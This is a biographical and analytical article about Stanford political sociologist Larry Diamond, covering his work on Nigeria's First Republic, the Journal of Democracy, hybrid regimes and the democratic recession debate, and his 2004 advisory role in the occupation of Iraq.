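# Larry Diamond: career and views on democracy, Iraq and digital authoritarianism

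## Education, Nigeria and a career at Stanford

Larry Diamond (born October 2, 1951, in Los Angeles) is an American political sociologist, a scholar of how social groups, wealth and beliefs shape politics. He works at Stanford University and has studied for about five decades why democracies emerge and why some last while others fail. He and Marc Plattner founded the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly for scholars and activists, which Diamond coedited for 32 years. He has also advised American government agencies and, for three months in 2004, the occupation authority in Iraq.

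Diamond came to AI late, through his study of politics. Stanford Magazine's *An Existential Moment for Democracy?* (2019) quotes his premise that "power that is not checked will sooner or later be misused." In 2010 he wrote about the internet and mobile phones as tools that could help citizens hold rulers to account. By 2019 he was warning that digital surveillance and AI could give rulers, above all in China, a new degree of control over citizens. He is mainly concerned with what governments do with the technology, and this concern is a small part of a body of work that begins with Nigeria in the 1960s.

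### Student years

Diamond earned all three of his degrees at Stanford. Stanford University's *Larry Diamond* lists a BA in political organization and behavior (1974), an MA from the Food Research Institute, which specialized in the economics of food and agriculture (1978), and a PhD in sociology (1980). In 1974 and 1975, he traveled through several countries interviewing people about democratic change and development. He first visited Nigeria in 1974. He told the Stanford Alumni Association, for *Larry Diamond in Southern Africa*, that he fell in love with Africa on that trip.

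Two sociologists guided Diamond's doctoral work. Alex Inkeles studied how schooling and factory work change people's attitudes in developing countries. Seymour Martin Lipset, Diamond's thesis adviser, wrote about the social conditions that sustain democracy, including economic development and a large middle class. In a speech, *Larry Diamond's Tribute to Seymour Martin Lipset* (2004), Diamond named moderation, tolerance and restraint among the values that Lipset considered the bedrock of democracy.

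Diamond also took from Lipset a theory about social divisions, or "cleavages". When these divisions cut across one another, a voter may share a religion with one group, an occupation with another and a region with a third. Having friends and interests on several sides of a quarrel gives the voter a reason to keep it mild. When the divisions coincide, as Diamond found they did in Nigeria, the same people oppose each other on every question.

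### Why Nigeria's First Republic fell

Nigeria became independent of Britain in 1960 as a federation with an elected parliament. Many observers thought it the most promising candidate in postcolonial Africa for liberal democracy, meaning free elections, strong civil liberties, a rule of law and checks on those in power. Soldiers overthrew the government in January 1966, and civil war followed the next year. Diamond's dissertation, *The Social Foundations of Democracy: The Case of Nigeria*, examined why the republic had failed. He reworked his answer while teaching sociology at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee from 1980 to 1985, first in an article and then in a book, *Class, Ethnicity and Democracy in Nigeria* (1988). Several Stanford biographies date the book to 1989, but the British edition carries a 1988 copyright, and Marenin (1989), in a review of the book, also gave 1988 for the American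 edition from Syracuse University Press.

To explain the collapse, Diamond examined how class, ethnicity and the state were connected. Other scholars had blamed Nigeria's political culture, its institutions, or competition among its ethnic groups, but he rejected each of these as the root cause. Olalere's *Dead on Arrival*, a review of the 2015 Nigerian edition, explains Diamond's reasoning in some detail.

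The Nigeria that Britain left behind was a poor country with a large government that controlled much of its wealth. Official marketing boards were the only lawful buyers of the main export crops, so officials decided what farmers earned. In 1964 the government employed 54% of all wage earners, and a new graduate in the civil service started at about 20 times the average farmer's income. People who wanted to rise needed public office or the favor of someone who held it.

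A ruling class therefore formed around power. The political scientist Richard Sklar had called it the "political class" and later switched to "managerial bourgeoisie", to make clear that it included business managers and senior officials as well as politicians. Diamond (1983), in *Class, Ethnicity, and the Democratic State*, kept the older name because this class "forms and consolidates its social dominance through political power". A family whose standing depends on office, rather than on land or a factory, may lose everything if it loses an election, so each side has a strong motive to cheat.

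Each Nigerian region had its own dominant people, ruling party and political class, so ethnic, regional, party and class divisions coincided almost perfectly. The Northern Region alone held 53.8% of the population at independence, so southern politicians feared permanent exclusion from federal power, while northerners feared domination by the better-educated south. Politicians on all sides played on these fears to win votes. On this account, ethnic hostility was real, but much of its force came from leaders competing for control of the state.

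Corruption both funded the contest and discredited it. Diamond's dissertation traced public money through the private businesses of leading figures in the Action Group, which governed the Western Region. Olalere reports that in the book, Diamond placed the party's leader, Obafemi Awolowo, "at the hub of an intricate financial network" that moved public funds to the party.

Diamond then followed the republic through five crises:

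- In 1962–63 rival leaders exploited a split in the Western Region's ruling party. The federal government declared a state of emergency there, and Awolowo went to prison.
- The regions padded their returns in the censuses of 1962 and 1963, since population determined their weight in federal politics.
- During the general strike of 1964 the labor minister toured the United States instead of negotiating.
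- A southern-led alliance boycotted the federal election later that year, without success.
- In 1965 the Western Region's government rigged its own election, and the region rose in revolt.

Each episode used up some of the public's belief that the system deserved obedience. When the army struck, many Nigerians rejoiced.

Olalere concludes that the country "was born to fail". Diamond's argument does not require that conclusion, because policy could loosen the tie between office and wealth. His argument was partly tested when civilian rule returned in 1979 under a constitution that drew on lessons from the first collapse. Diamond saw the new republic at close range as a Fulbright lecturer at Bayero University in the northern city of Kano in 1982–83. In *Democracy's Arc*, his farewell essay for the *Journal*, Diamond (2022) described how corruption ravaged the government despite abundant oil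 money, and then ruined the 1983 election. The army took over on the last day of that year. The improved constitution had not prevented a second collapse, which fits his doubts about purely institutional explanations. But the oil boom had also raised the value of office, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the constitution, and two failures in one country could not show whether the pattern held elsewhere.

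### The 26-country study and the third wave

Diamond took that question to Lipset before leaving Nigeria in late 1983 and proposed a comparison across several regions. The proposal grew into a study of 26 countries, which the two men led with Juan Linz, a Yale political scientist known for his work on how democracies break down. They published the results from 1988 onward in the series *Democracy in Developing Countries*. The three editors used the word "pseudodemocracy" for regimes that held elections but did not let the opposition genuinely compete for power, and Diamond has since applied it to Nigeria's First Republic. Scholars now more often speak of hybrid regimes, which mix multiparty elections with authoritarian practices.

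In 1985, while the study was under way, Diamond left Vanderbilt for the Hoover Institution, a public policy research institute on the Stanford campus. Lipset was also a fellow there by the end of the decade. Diamond became a senior fellow in 2001.

The project coincided with a rise in the number of democracies. On April 25, 1974, left-wing officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. Elected government then spread through Southern Europe, Latin America and parts of Asia, in what the Harvard political scientist Samuel Huntington called the "third wave" of democratization. By Diamond's figures, democracies made up a quarter of the world's states in 1974, about 40% at the end of 1988 and a clear majority by 1995. About forty countries became democracies in the five years to 1994, after communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe. In History News Network's *Larry Diamond*, he called the process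 the "greatest transformation of the way states are governed" in history.

### The *Journal of Democracy*

Early in 1989 Diamond and Plattner began planning a periodical about these changes. Plattner was then director of program at the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a Washington nonprofit funded mainly by an annual appropriation from Congress. NED makes grants to democratic groups abroad, both directly and through four affiliated institutes with ties to the two main American parties, business and organized labor. Diamond already had a subject and a network of authors from the comparative study, and both Linz and Lipset joined the first editorial board. Plattner recalled in CIMA's *Journal of Democracy 25 Years In* that little had yet been written about democracy in developing countries.

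The first issue of the *Journal of Democracy* appeared in January 1990. In the opening editorial, *Why the "Journal of Democracy"*, Plattner and Diamond (1990) complained that democrats in poor countries worked in isolation and had almost no contact with those under communist rule. They hoped to help "unify what is becoming a worldwide democratic movement," an unusual aim for a political science journal. The advance notice, *Introducing the Journal of Democracy*, promised scholarship on the conditions for democracy, reports by activists, journalists and trade unionists, interviews, key documents and election news. Wuer Kaixi, a student leader of the Tiananmen Square protests of spring 1989, was among the first contributors.

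Its editing also differs from the academic norm. The *Journal* is written for general readers, and its editors commission most of the articles and send only some submissions to outside specialists for review. This lets participants publish while events are still unfolding, but a quarterly still struggled to keep up. In Democracy Paradox's *Marc Plattner Has Quite a Bit to Say About Democracy* (2023), Plattner recalled an article in the first issue on the struggle against Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega. American troops removed Noriega between printing and publication, and the editors added a note at the foot of the page.

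Articles in the *Journal of Democracy* get a weaker outside check than full peer review would give. Money from Congress also raised doubts. The sociologist William I. Robinson, in *Promoting Polyarchy* (1996), attacked NED for aiding independent trade unions in Poland during the 1980s, which he saw as part of an American effort to destabilize the government there. Plattner and Diamond had promised pluralism from the start, and the *Journal* published articles that challenged the hopes of democracy promoters. The best known is Thomas Carothers's 2002 essay, which disputed the belief that countries leaving dictatorship were generally moving toward democracy.

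### Taiwan, CDDRL and the *Journal*'s move

From 1994 to 2009 Diamond and Plattner also directed NED's research arm, the International Forum for Democratic Studies. In August 1995 the Forum and a Taiwanese institute held a four-day conference in Taiwan on consolidation, the process by which democracy becomes so widely accepted that it is unlikely to break down. Diamond spent 1997–98 as a visiting scholar in Taipei and helped to develop the Asian Barometer, a survey of citizens across Asia that uses comparable questions about politics and government. Such surveys let researchers check directly whether people support democracy. In his work on Nigeria, Diamond had to infer this largely from events.

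In 2002 Diamond also became a senior fellow at what is now the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), Stanford's main center for research on international affairs. He belongs to both FSI and Hoover, which are separate bodies. He directed FSI's Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) from 2009 to 2015, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Larry Diamond*, and was succeeded by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. CDDRL combines research with training for civic leaders from developing countries and new democracies.

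Diamond stepped down as coeditor in January 2022 with his 129th issue. Tarek Masoud of Harvard replaced him, working alongside William Dobson, who had succeeded Plattner. Four years later the *Journal* left NED. CDDRL's *New Partnership Brings Journal of Democracy to Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development* (2026) announced that the center would support the *Journal*'s production from May 15, 2026. Johns Hopkins University Press remains the publisher.

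The *Journal of Democracy* separated from NED after a funding crisis. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut off NED's access to its funds until a judge intervened, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *Center on Democracy, Development, and the Rule of Law begins partnership with* the *Journal*. It is unclear how far this drove the separation. Dobson told Goldberg that independence was in the *Journal*'s best interest, while the editors insisted in a note that NED's commitment had never wavered. The *Journal* is now an independent nonprofit that contracts with CDDRL to produce its issues. CDDRL's current director, Kathryn Stoner, said that the center has the largest institutional presence on the editorial board. According to the *Journal*, its editors alone decide what to print.

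Diamond, now 75, still holds several posts at Stanford. The newest official biography, CDDRL's *Larry Diamond*, lists him as the William L. Clayton Senior Fellow at Hoover, the Mosbacher Senior Fellow in Global Democracy at FSI, a Bass University Fellow in Undergraduate Education, and professor by courtesy of political science and sociology. He chairs the faculty of the Jan Koum Israel Studies Program and co-leads both Hoover's project on Taiwan in the Indo-Pacific and the Global Digital Policy Incubator, a technology policy program at FSI's Cyber Policy Center.

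## What makes democracy last, and whether it is in decline

Diamond bases his theory of democracy on a definition with two levels. In an electoral democracy, citizens choose and replace their leaders in regular, free and fair multiparty elections. A liberal democracy also protects liberties and restrains its rulers. Many countries reached the lower level during the third wave and went no further. Diamond came to think these democracies were the most likely to fail.

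### Elections without democracy

By the 1990s many governments held multiparty elections that they did not intend to lose. The political scientist Terry Karl had already warned against judging a regime by its elections alone. Voters in Central America in the 1980s could choose among parties, but the military kept much of the power and abused human rights. Diamond agreed, but added that even a purely electoral test is demanding, because it requires that parties can campaign without violence, that neutral officials run the vote and the count, and that the winners actually govern.

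In *Thinking About Hybrid Regimes* (2002), Diamond classified the world's 192 states as they stood at the end of 2001. The essay introduced a group of *Journal of Democracy* articles headed "Elections Without Democracy". He separated liberal from electoral democracies using ratings from Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit that scores political rights and civil liberties in every country from 1 (most free) to 7.

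| Regime type | Distinguishing feature | States | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections; average Freedom House score of 2.0 or better | 73 | 38% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair elections; weaker liberties | 31 | 16% |
| Ambiguous | Observers disagree on whether it is democratic | 17 | 9% |
| Competitive authoritarian | Unfair elections, but a serious opposition | 21 | 11% |
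| Hegemonic electoral authoritarian | Elections are largely a façade | 25 | 13% |
| Politically closed | No multiparty competition | 25 | 13% |

Singapore belongs in the hegemonic group. It had legal opposition parties and regular elections, yet the ruling party repeatedly won more than 95% of the seats in parliament. To separate hegemonic from competitive regimes, Diamond looked at the ruling party's share of seats, its presidential candidate's share of the vote, the ruler's years in office and the Freedom House scores. He used no formula to combine them and offered the results as illustrations. Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe had ruled for 22 years, but his party won only a bare majority in 2000, so Diamond called his regime competitive.

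Hybrid regimes had multiplied faster than democracies. Diamond counted about half a dozen in 1974 and between 45 and 60 in 2001, depending on how one classifies the ambiguous cases. He wrote that an opposition can win in such a regime, but only with far more unity, skill and courage than it would need in a democracy.

### Consolidation and the quality of democracy

Scholars use the word "consolidation" to distinguish democracies that are secure from those that have survived by luck. In *Is the Third Wave of Democratization Over?*, Diamond (1997) defined it as the process by which all significant political groups, and the public at large, come to regard democracy as better for their society than any realistic alternative. They must also commit themselves to the country's particular constitutional rules, however badly the government of the day performs. Some scholars had defined consolidation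 as survival itself, which makes the concept useless for explaining why a democracy survives.

Adam Przeworski held that democracy lasts when each party is better off accepting an election loss than overturning the system, whether or not anyone believes the system is legitimate. Other theorists looked only at agreement among elites. Diamond thought neither explanation was enough, because without broad public support new leaders will eventually arise who reject the rules. Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, doubted that the concept of democratic consolidation was needed, because democracy had endured in Brazil, Argentina, Bolivia and Ecuador despite weak institutions.

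Diamond answered O'Donnell with the example of Pakistan. Power there had changed hands twice through elections, which satisfied Samuel Huntington's well-known test of consolidation. But the defeated prime minister then organized paralyzing strikes, hoping to force early elections or provoke the army into dismissing the winner. The winner responded by investigating his businesses and having his elderly father arrested. Diamond called Pakistan a "hollow democracy" that might persist for years without being consolidated. The army seized power in October 1999.

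In the same paper he named five older democracies that showed signs of weakening: India, Sri Lanka, Venezuela, Colombia and Fiji. By his later counts, democracy broke down in Fiji in 2000, Venezuela in 2004 and Sri Lanka in 2010, and by 2024 he had stopped counting India as a democracy. Colombia's democracy improved. This is a good record for a forecast, although Diamond both made the forecast and judged the outcomes. He was less accurate about which democracies were safe. In 2015 he listed Poland, South Korea and Chile among the third-wave democracies that were "firmly consolidated and secure". That same year, a populist government in Poland began an eight-year slide away from liberal democracy, which voters ended in 2023.

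In *Developing Democracy* (1999), Diamond rejected the idea that a country must become rich or acquire the right culture before it can consolidate its democracy. He saw democracy everywhere as unfinished and listed conditions that help it take root: strong political institutions, constitutional designs that suit the society, decentralized power, an active civil society, and better economic and political performance. Drawing on opinion surveys in developing and postcommunist countries, he argued that freedom, transparency and the rule of law build public belief in the system. He therefore disagreed with rulers who claimed that order had to come first, and held that a fragile democracy becomes safer by becoming more liberal.

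With the Italian political scientist Leonardo Morlino, he then broke the idea of a better democracy into parts. Diamond and Morlino (2004), in *The Quality of Democracy*, named eight dimensions:

- freedom
- the rule of law
- vertical accountability, meaning that citizens can call officials to account, above all by voting them out
- horizontal accountability, meaning that courts, legislatures and other public bodies can check the executive
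- responsiveness to what citizens want
- equality
- participation
- competition

They found that the eight tend to improve or decline together. For example, an elected president who takes control of the courts can use them against rival parties and newspapers, so a loss of horizontal accountability soon reduces competition and freedom too.

### Performance, legitimacy and power

*The Spirit of Democracy* (2008) is Diamond's broadest statement of the hopeful side of this theory. He argued that people in every region and culture value democracy and that poor countries can sustain it, as India, Costa Rica and Botswana had. He saw bad government as the main danger. In what he calls a predatory state, people grow rich by capturing public money instead of producing anything, and citizens who see this lose faith in the elections that put such people in office. The argument extends his account of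 Nigeria in the 1960s. As one remedy, he has suggested paying some oil revenue directly to citizens, which would give them a reason to watch what officials do with the rest.

By the time of *Ill Winds* (2019), Diamond had turned to threats that poor countries could not meet alone, which the subtitle lists as "Russian Rage, Chinese Ambition, and American Complacency". In his account, Russia's rulers try to discredit and disrupt democracies, while China's use money, media and covert influence, aided by digital technology, to bend foreign institutions to their purposes. Americans assumed that their own democracy would last without effort. In a related essay, *Breaking Out of the Democratic Slump*, he argued that elected populists, rather than foreign powers, usually destroy democracies, by taking over the courts and other institutions meant to restrain them. A weaker and less confident West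 makes this easier, because populists have less to fear from abroad.

In *Power, Performance, and Legitimacy*, Diamond (2024) joined the domestic and foreign parts of the argument. He takes the term legitimacy from Seymour Martin Lipset, and it means the belief that a country's political system is the right one for it. A democracy that delivers growth, order and honest government for many years builds up legitimacy that can help sustain it in a crisis. Older democracies can use up this reserve, which new ones don't yet have. In South Africa, the share of people who preferred democracy to every alternative fell by 21 points in seven years, to 43% in 2022, amid mass unemployment and corruption. Across Latin America, support for democracy fell from 65% in 2010 to 48%.

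Power matters because governments copy and follow strong countries. The G7 group of rich democracies saw its share of world output fall from 42% to 30% after 2002. Diamond argued that democracies must therefore arm, trade and make their case more effectively, and he saw the defense of Ukraine and Taiwan as part of the same cause. He credited American pressure on the Brazilian army and politicians with helping to secure Brazil's 2022 election result.

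The link between a democracy's performance and its survival is the most disputable step in Diamond's argument. Larry Bartels, an American political scientist who studied European opinion surveys, concluded that democracies erode because of leaders' ambitions, not because voters have turned against democracy. Diamond's own evidence partly supports Bartels. In 2024 two-thirds of Africans surveyed in 36 countries still preferred democracy, and elected rulers caused most of the breakdowns he has counted since 2000. Performance may matter mainly because it affects whether citizens resist such a ruler. Tunisians, tired of corrupt and quarreling parties, stood by or applauded when President Kais Saied closed parliament in 2021. Performance can also help an autocrat, as in El Salvador, where Nayib Bukele dismantled checks on his power and stayed hugely popular because he crushed the gangs.

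### The case for a democratic recession

Since 2008 Diamond has described the worldwide trend as a democratic recession. He made the fullest early case for this view in *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession* (2015). The number of electoral democracies grew or held steady almost every year from 1975 until 2007. From 2006 on it moved between 114 and 119, about 60% of the world's states, with no net gain. The average Freedom House score, where lower is freer, reached its best level of 3.22 in 2005 and then worsened to about 3.30.

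These are small changes, and Diamond called the recession "mild but protracted". But he was alarmed by how often democracies were failing and by the loss of freedom in important countries. He counted 25 breakdowns of democracy between 2000 and 2014, 18 of them after 2005. Over the whole period, 17.6% of democracies failed, compared with 12.7% in the preceding 15 years. The military intervened in only eight of the 25 cases. In 13, elected rulers rigged elections or gradually suppressed the opposition, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. Diamond also examined 27 large or strategically important countries outside the established West. Fifteen had become less free since 2005, by Freedom House's scores or his own judgment, and only Singapore and Pakistan had become freer.

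Diamond accepted Freedom House's classification of democracies unless he found persuasive evidence against it, and in most years he counted two to five fewer than it did. Breakdowns were difficult to date when democracy declined gradually. He placed the end of Russian democracy in 2000, the year of Vladimir Putin's dubious first-round victory, while Freedom House placed it in 2005. His count for the start of the third wave also changed, from 39 democracies in the 2002 essay to about 46 in the 2015 essay. Ten of the 25 breakdowns had ended in a return to democracy by 2014, although democracy then broke down again in Thailand, Bangladesh and Guinea-Bissau.

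Diamond's figures became much worse over the next decade. In 2024 he left out states with fewer than a million people, because most of them are democracies and distort the totals. Among the rest, the share that were electoral democracies had fallen from 57% in 2006 to about 43%. The share that were liberal democracies fell only from 34% to 30%, so the losses came mainly among illiberal democracies, as his theory would predict. Autocracies had also become less likely to turn democratic. In the decade to 1992, 36% of them did, compared with 12% in the decade to 2022.

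His most striking number needs more caution. He wrote that the share of the world's people living under democracy had dropped from 55% to 25%, assuming that India and Indonesia no longer qualified. He called both judgments difficult, and the indices he used disagreed about both countries. The two hold about a fifth of the world's people, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Counting by states is much safer here, because counting both as democracies would add little more than one percentage point to the 43%.

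### Measurement and starting points

Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of the University of Toronto, who had coined the term "competitive authoritarianism", replied to Diamond in the same issue of the *Journal*. In *The Myth of Democratic Recession*, Levitsky and Way (2015) compared four indices of democracy. On all four, the world's average score was at least as high in 2013 as in the earliest year they compared. Even since 2005, only Freedom House's average had fallen, from 0.63 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered democracy remarkably resilient, given a financial crisis in the West, high oil prices and the growing strength of China and Russia.

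Much of this dispute concerns measurement, especially how democratic a country must have been before its decline counts as a breakdown. Diamond counts a breakdown whenever a system of reasonably free and fair elections falls below that standard. Levitsky and Way counted one only if an elected government had previously held free elections and peacefully handed power to an elected successor. Their rule excludes 16 of the 25 breakdowns. Of the nine left, only five countries were still authoritarian in 2014, including the tiny Solomon Islands.

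Their other objection is that the starting point is wrong, because Western observers around 1990 mistook weak dictatorships for transitions to democracy. Many dictators had lost their foreign backers and run out of money to pay their soldiers and police, so they tolerated rivals they could not suppress. On this view, Boris Yeltsin presided over a Russian state in disarray, and Putin later rebuilt an authoritarian government without destroying a democratic one. Diamond counts Russia as a lost democracy. The two sides agree on nearly everything that happened there, so better data on the Putin years could not settle whether Russia had a democracy to lose.

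Diamond replied in 2024 that the countries where democracy had since failed or come close to failing, among them Benin, El Salvador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, had all once been "genuine, competitive democracies". Turkey is a weak example. Levitsky and Way had denied that it was democratic before Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party came to power, and Diamond himself had listed it in 2002 among the countries that were hard to classify, noting that the army repeatedly had a popular party disqualified. Benin and El Salvador are stronger examples, since power had passed peacefully between rival parties in both. Levitsky and Way have also kept to their view, complaining in *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024) that the field had swung "from extreme optimism in the 1990s to extreme pessimism today".

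Scholars later disagreed about whether expert scores exaggerate democracy's decline. Diamond now tracks trends by averaging three measures into a 100-point scale: Freedom House's, the Economist Intelligence Unit's, and the liberal democracy index of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys thousands of country experts. Between 2006 and 2022, thirty democracies fell at least five points from their peak on this scale, and only six rose as much from their low. But all three measures depend heavily on expert judgment. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade and suggested that bad news might have led experts to grade more harshly. V-Dem's researchers replied that such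 counts miss the subtle methods of modern autocrats, and that they saw little evidence of harsher grading.

If experts do share a bias, averaging three expert-based measures will not remove it. Countable facts can also mislead, because a ruler who controls television and redraws districts can win an election that looks normal in the statistics. Diamond described Viktor Orbán's Hungary in these terms in 2024, calling it "a very clever autocracy" when others still classed it as a democracy. Orbán lost power in an election in 2026. Diamond's theory allows for opposition victories in hybrid regimes, so the result does not prove him wrong, but it does show how close Hungary was to the line between autocracy and democracy.

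The newest figures give some support to both sides. In *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026), International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization based in Stockholm, found that more countries declined than advanced for the eleventh year in a row. Yet 81% of its indicators across all countries had not changed, and its secretary-general described the result as stagnation. The rule of law was especially weak, falling further from an already low level, which fits Diamond's long-standing view that bad governance comes before the loss of elections.

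### The United States and the votes of October 2026

International IDEA also singled out the United States as the most prominent example of the weakening rule of law. Diamond's own concerns about the country have changed. In 2015 he wrote about a deadlocked Congress that could not pass a budget, costly campaigns and low turnout. By 2025 he was writing about a president who wanted too much power. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* put his verdict in a headline: "At this point, we are a liberal democracy in decline." On his scale, the decline began earlier. The United States was the only advanced industrial democracy among the large countries that lost at least five points between 2006 and 2022.

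Diamond signed an international declaration in 2025 warning of a return of fascism, but he had reservations about the word. In *Professor Diamond*, an interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, he said that no government today fully matched those of Hitler or Mussolini. He preferred the term "fascistic properties", and he saw some in what Donald Trump was trying to build, including the intimidation of opponents and his followers' celebration of violence. He said democracies usually end through "incremental strangulation", in which a leader demonizes the opposition, weakens the legislature and the courts, and then subdues the civil service, business and the press. This can take years, and people may still be arguing over whether the country is a democracy after it has stopped being one.

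One of Diamond's remedies is ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. This makes a candidate whom most voters reject less likely to win with a third of the vote. Diamond admitted that changing electoral rules can have unintended effects. The reform also works slowly and would do little to restrain a president already in office.

In *A New Day for Democracy* (2026), an online essay for the *Journal*, he suggested that the recession might be starting to end. He based this on three events of a single Sunday, October 25, 2026:

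- **Serbia:** President Aleksandar Vučić's side lost a parliamentary election after fourteen years of his increasingly repressive rule. Students had protested for two years, since a station canopy collapsed and killed sixteen people, and their movement had put up candidates for all 250 seats.
- **Brazil:** President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defeated Flavio Bolsonaro, whose father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, is in prison after an attempted coup.
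- **Venezuela:** The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned to the country after at least seven failed attempts in recent months.

Diamond compared the day to the fall of the Berlin Wall and other turning points in history, but said only that the events "might someday be viewed" as the beginning of the end. He also pointed to a longer series of election defeats for autocrats or illiberal candidates, which began in Brazil in 2022, continued in Poland, Moldova, Sri Lanka and Romania, and reached Hungary in 2026.

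By Diamond's own definition, the three events amount to less than the comparison implies. Brazil was already a democracy and avoided a danger. Machado's return did not change who governs Venezuela. Only Serbia, which Diamond had classed as competitive authoritarian, could become a new democracy, and he said the students there had succeeded "at least in securing a democratic election victory". The new majority still has to govern with courts, media and security services shaped under Vučić. In Bangladesh, where a mass movement drove out a despot in 2024, Diamond already saw dominant-party politics returning.

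## Iraq and the limits of outside help

In early 2004, Diamond advised the American occupation of Iraq, which was trying to bring democracy to the country. He spent the next two years explaining why the occupation was failing.

### Three months in Baghdad

A US-led coalition invaded Iraq in March 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks. The Pentagon expected to hand power quickly to a group of Iraqi exiles led by Ahmed Chalabi. Looting and disorder ended that plan, and in May the United States set up the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), an occupation government under the American diplomat L. Paul Bremer. The CPA held supreme power until June 28, 2004. Bremer appointed a Governing Council of 25 Iraqis in July 2003, but he could veto its decisions.

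Bremer originally planned to keep control until Iraqis had adopted a permanent constitution and elected a government under it. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most revered cleric of Iraq's Shiite majority, ruled that only an elected body could write that constitution. On November 15, 2003, Washington announced a faster timetable. The Council would adopt an interim constitution by the end of February, a system of caucuses would choose a parliament, and Iraqis would regain sovereignty on June 30.

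Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser and a former Stanford provost, made the request to Diamond. Kirkus Reviews, writing about *Squandered Victory*, dates the call to November 11. *Losing the peace* (Kazak, 2005) recounts that Diamond was traveling when her increasingly urgent messages reached him, and that he hoped they were not about Iraq. He told Democracy Now!, in *Fmr. CPA Adviser on Iraq Invasion* (2004), that Rice knew he was not a Republican. He had also opposed the invasion, warning in a prewar essay that American "imperial overreach" was a greater danger than Saddam's weapons programs. Once the war had happened, though, he thought it worth trying to build a democratic peace.

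From January 2004, Diamond was a senior adviser in the CPA's Governance Office. The blog Musings on Iraq (2019) lists him among the five people who drew up the interim constitution, but by his own account, Iraqi and Iraqi-American lawyers did the initial writing, and CPA advisers worked alongside them. He later said that the career ambassadors in Baghdad should have been negotiating with the Iraqis, "not a twenty-four-year-old recent college graduate, and not me."

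In a February 2005 lecture at UCLA, Diamond described one dispute from those negotiations. American officials wanted treaties to take effect on the prime minister's signature alone, which would have made it easier to obtain permanent military bases. The Iraqis asked for a two-thirds vote of parliament, like the one the US Senate requires. On the final night of drafting, the two sides settled on a simple majority. Diamond strongly objected to the American position, which he thought fed suspicion that American troops would never leave.

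The Council signed the document on March 8. It protected individual rights and kept the Kurdish region's autonomy, but a late addition, Article 61c, caused an outcry. The article let two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces reject the permanent constitution, and three provinces were mostly Kurdish. Diamond explained the text at public meetings in Baghdad, Basra and four other cities. Many people brought a leaflet that called it a "dictatorship of the minorities" and asked how anyone could adopt such a law without public debate.

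Diamond proposed a compromise to Bremer that would have moved the three-province veto from the referendum to parliament and limited it to questions of federalism. He did not know whether Sistani would accept this, and the CPA did not take it up. In the referendum of October 2005, the veto nearly defeated the constitution, an outcome its Kurdish drafters had not intended. Two mainly Sunni Arab provinces rejected the constitution by more than two-thirds, and a third province voted no by a smaller majority.

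Diamond's last working day in Iraq was March 31, 2004. He spent part of it in the city of Hilla with Sayyid Farqad al-Qizwini, a pro-democracy cleric whom a Shiite militia had threatened with death. Qizwini begged the Americans to break up the militias within a week. Diamond thought this a little exaggerated, but uprisings broke out in Shiite and Sunni areas within days. Citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, Miller (2004) writes in *Iraq War* that Diamond went home in April for what was supposed to be a short break and was too discouraged to return.

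### Diamond's diagnosis

That September, in *What Went Wrong in Iraq*, Diamond (2004) put security first. He argued that a country needs a state before it can have a democracy, and that a state must hold a monopoly on the use of force. Without that monopoly, candidates cannot campaign safely and investors stay away. The coalition never had as many as 170,000 troops in Iraq. Diamond estimated that about 300,000 might have secured the country, if they included many more military police and tens of thousands of soldiers on the borders.

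He blamed the shortage on the Pentagon's planning. The State Department's Future of Iraq project had produced more than a dozen volumes, one of which predicted looting and a rise in violent crime. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's officials set this work aside and kept the project's director out of Iraq, because they expected Iraqis to welcome the invaders.

The CPA then gave Iraqis reasons to fight. Bremer dissolved the army, which left tens of thousands of armed men with no role in the new order. He also barred so many members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs that some schools lost all their teachers. Both measures fell hardest on Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, who had long dominated the state. So the occupation had too few soldiers to contain an insurgency and was helping the insurgents recruit.

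Diamond thought an "obsession with control" ran through all of this. Reading from *Squandered Victory* (2005), he recalled his third night in Baghdad, when a colleague came back exasperated from a meeting of the Governing Council. She complained that the Council was issuing orders and ministers were starting to carry them out. Several staff members burst out laughing, because they were supposed to be there to help Iraqis govern themselves.

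The CPA was much less firm with the militias. In August 2003 an Iraqi court issued a warrant for Muqtada al-Sadr, a radical young Shiite cleric, over the murder of a moderate rival. American officials kept the warrant sealed while Sadr's followers seized public buildings and ran illegal religious courts. In March 2004 his followers destroyed a village of about 1,000 people. The CPA finally closed his newspaper but left his fighters alone, and he responded with a revolt across the south. Other parties also kept private armies, which included at least 50,000 Kurdish fighters. In June, a few weeks before it ceased to exist, the CPA released its plan to disband these forces.

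Diamond partly agreed with Bremer on elections. Iraq had no voter register or electoral law in 2003, and an early national vote would have favored Islamist parties that had organized underground or in Iran. But he thought local elections could have gone ahead. Food-ration records covered about 90% of the population, and a few towns in the British-run south used them to hold votes. Bremer blocked most plans for local elections, partly because a successful one would have undercut his claim that a national election was impossible.

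Diamond also disliked the electoral system that the United Nations recommended, which treated the whole country as a single district, so a region would lose seats if violence or a boycott kept people at home. He called for postponing the January 2005 election so that negotiators could bring in Sunni groups willing to leave the insurgency. The vote went ahead, and most Sunni Arabs stayed away. Diamond was moved by the courage of those who voted and admitted the day had gone better than he expected. He had predicted that the main Shiite alliance could win 30 to 35% of the vote, but it won 48% and a narrow majority of the seats.

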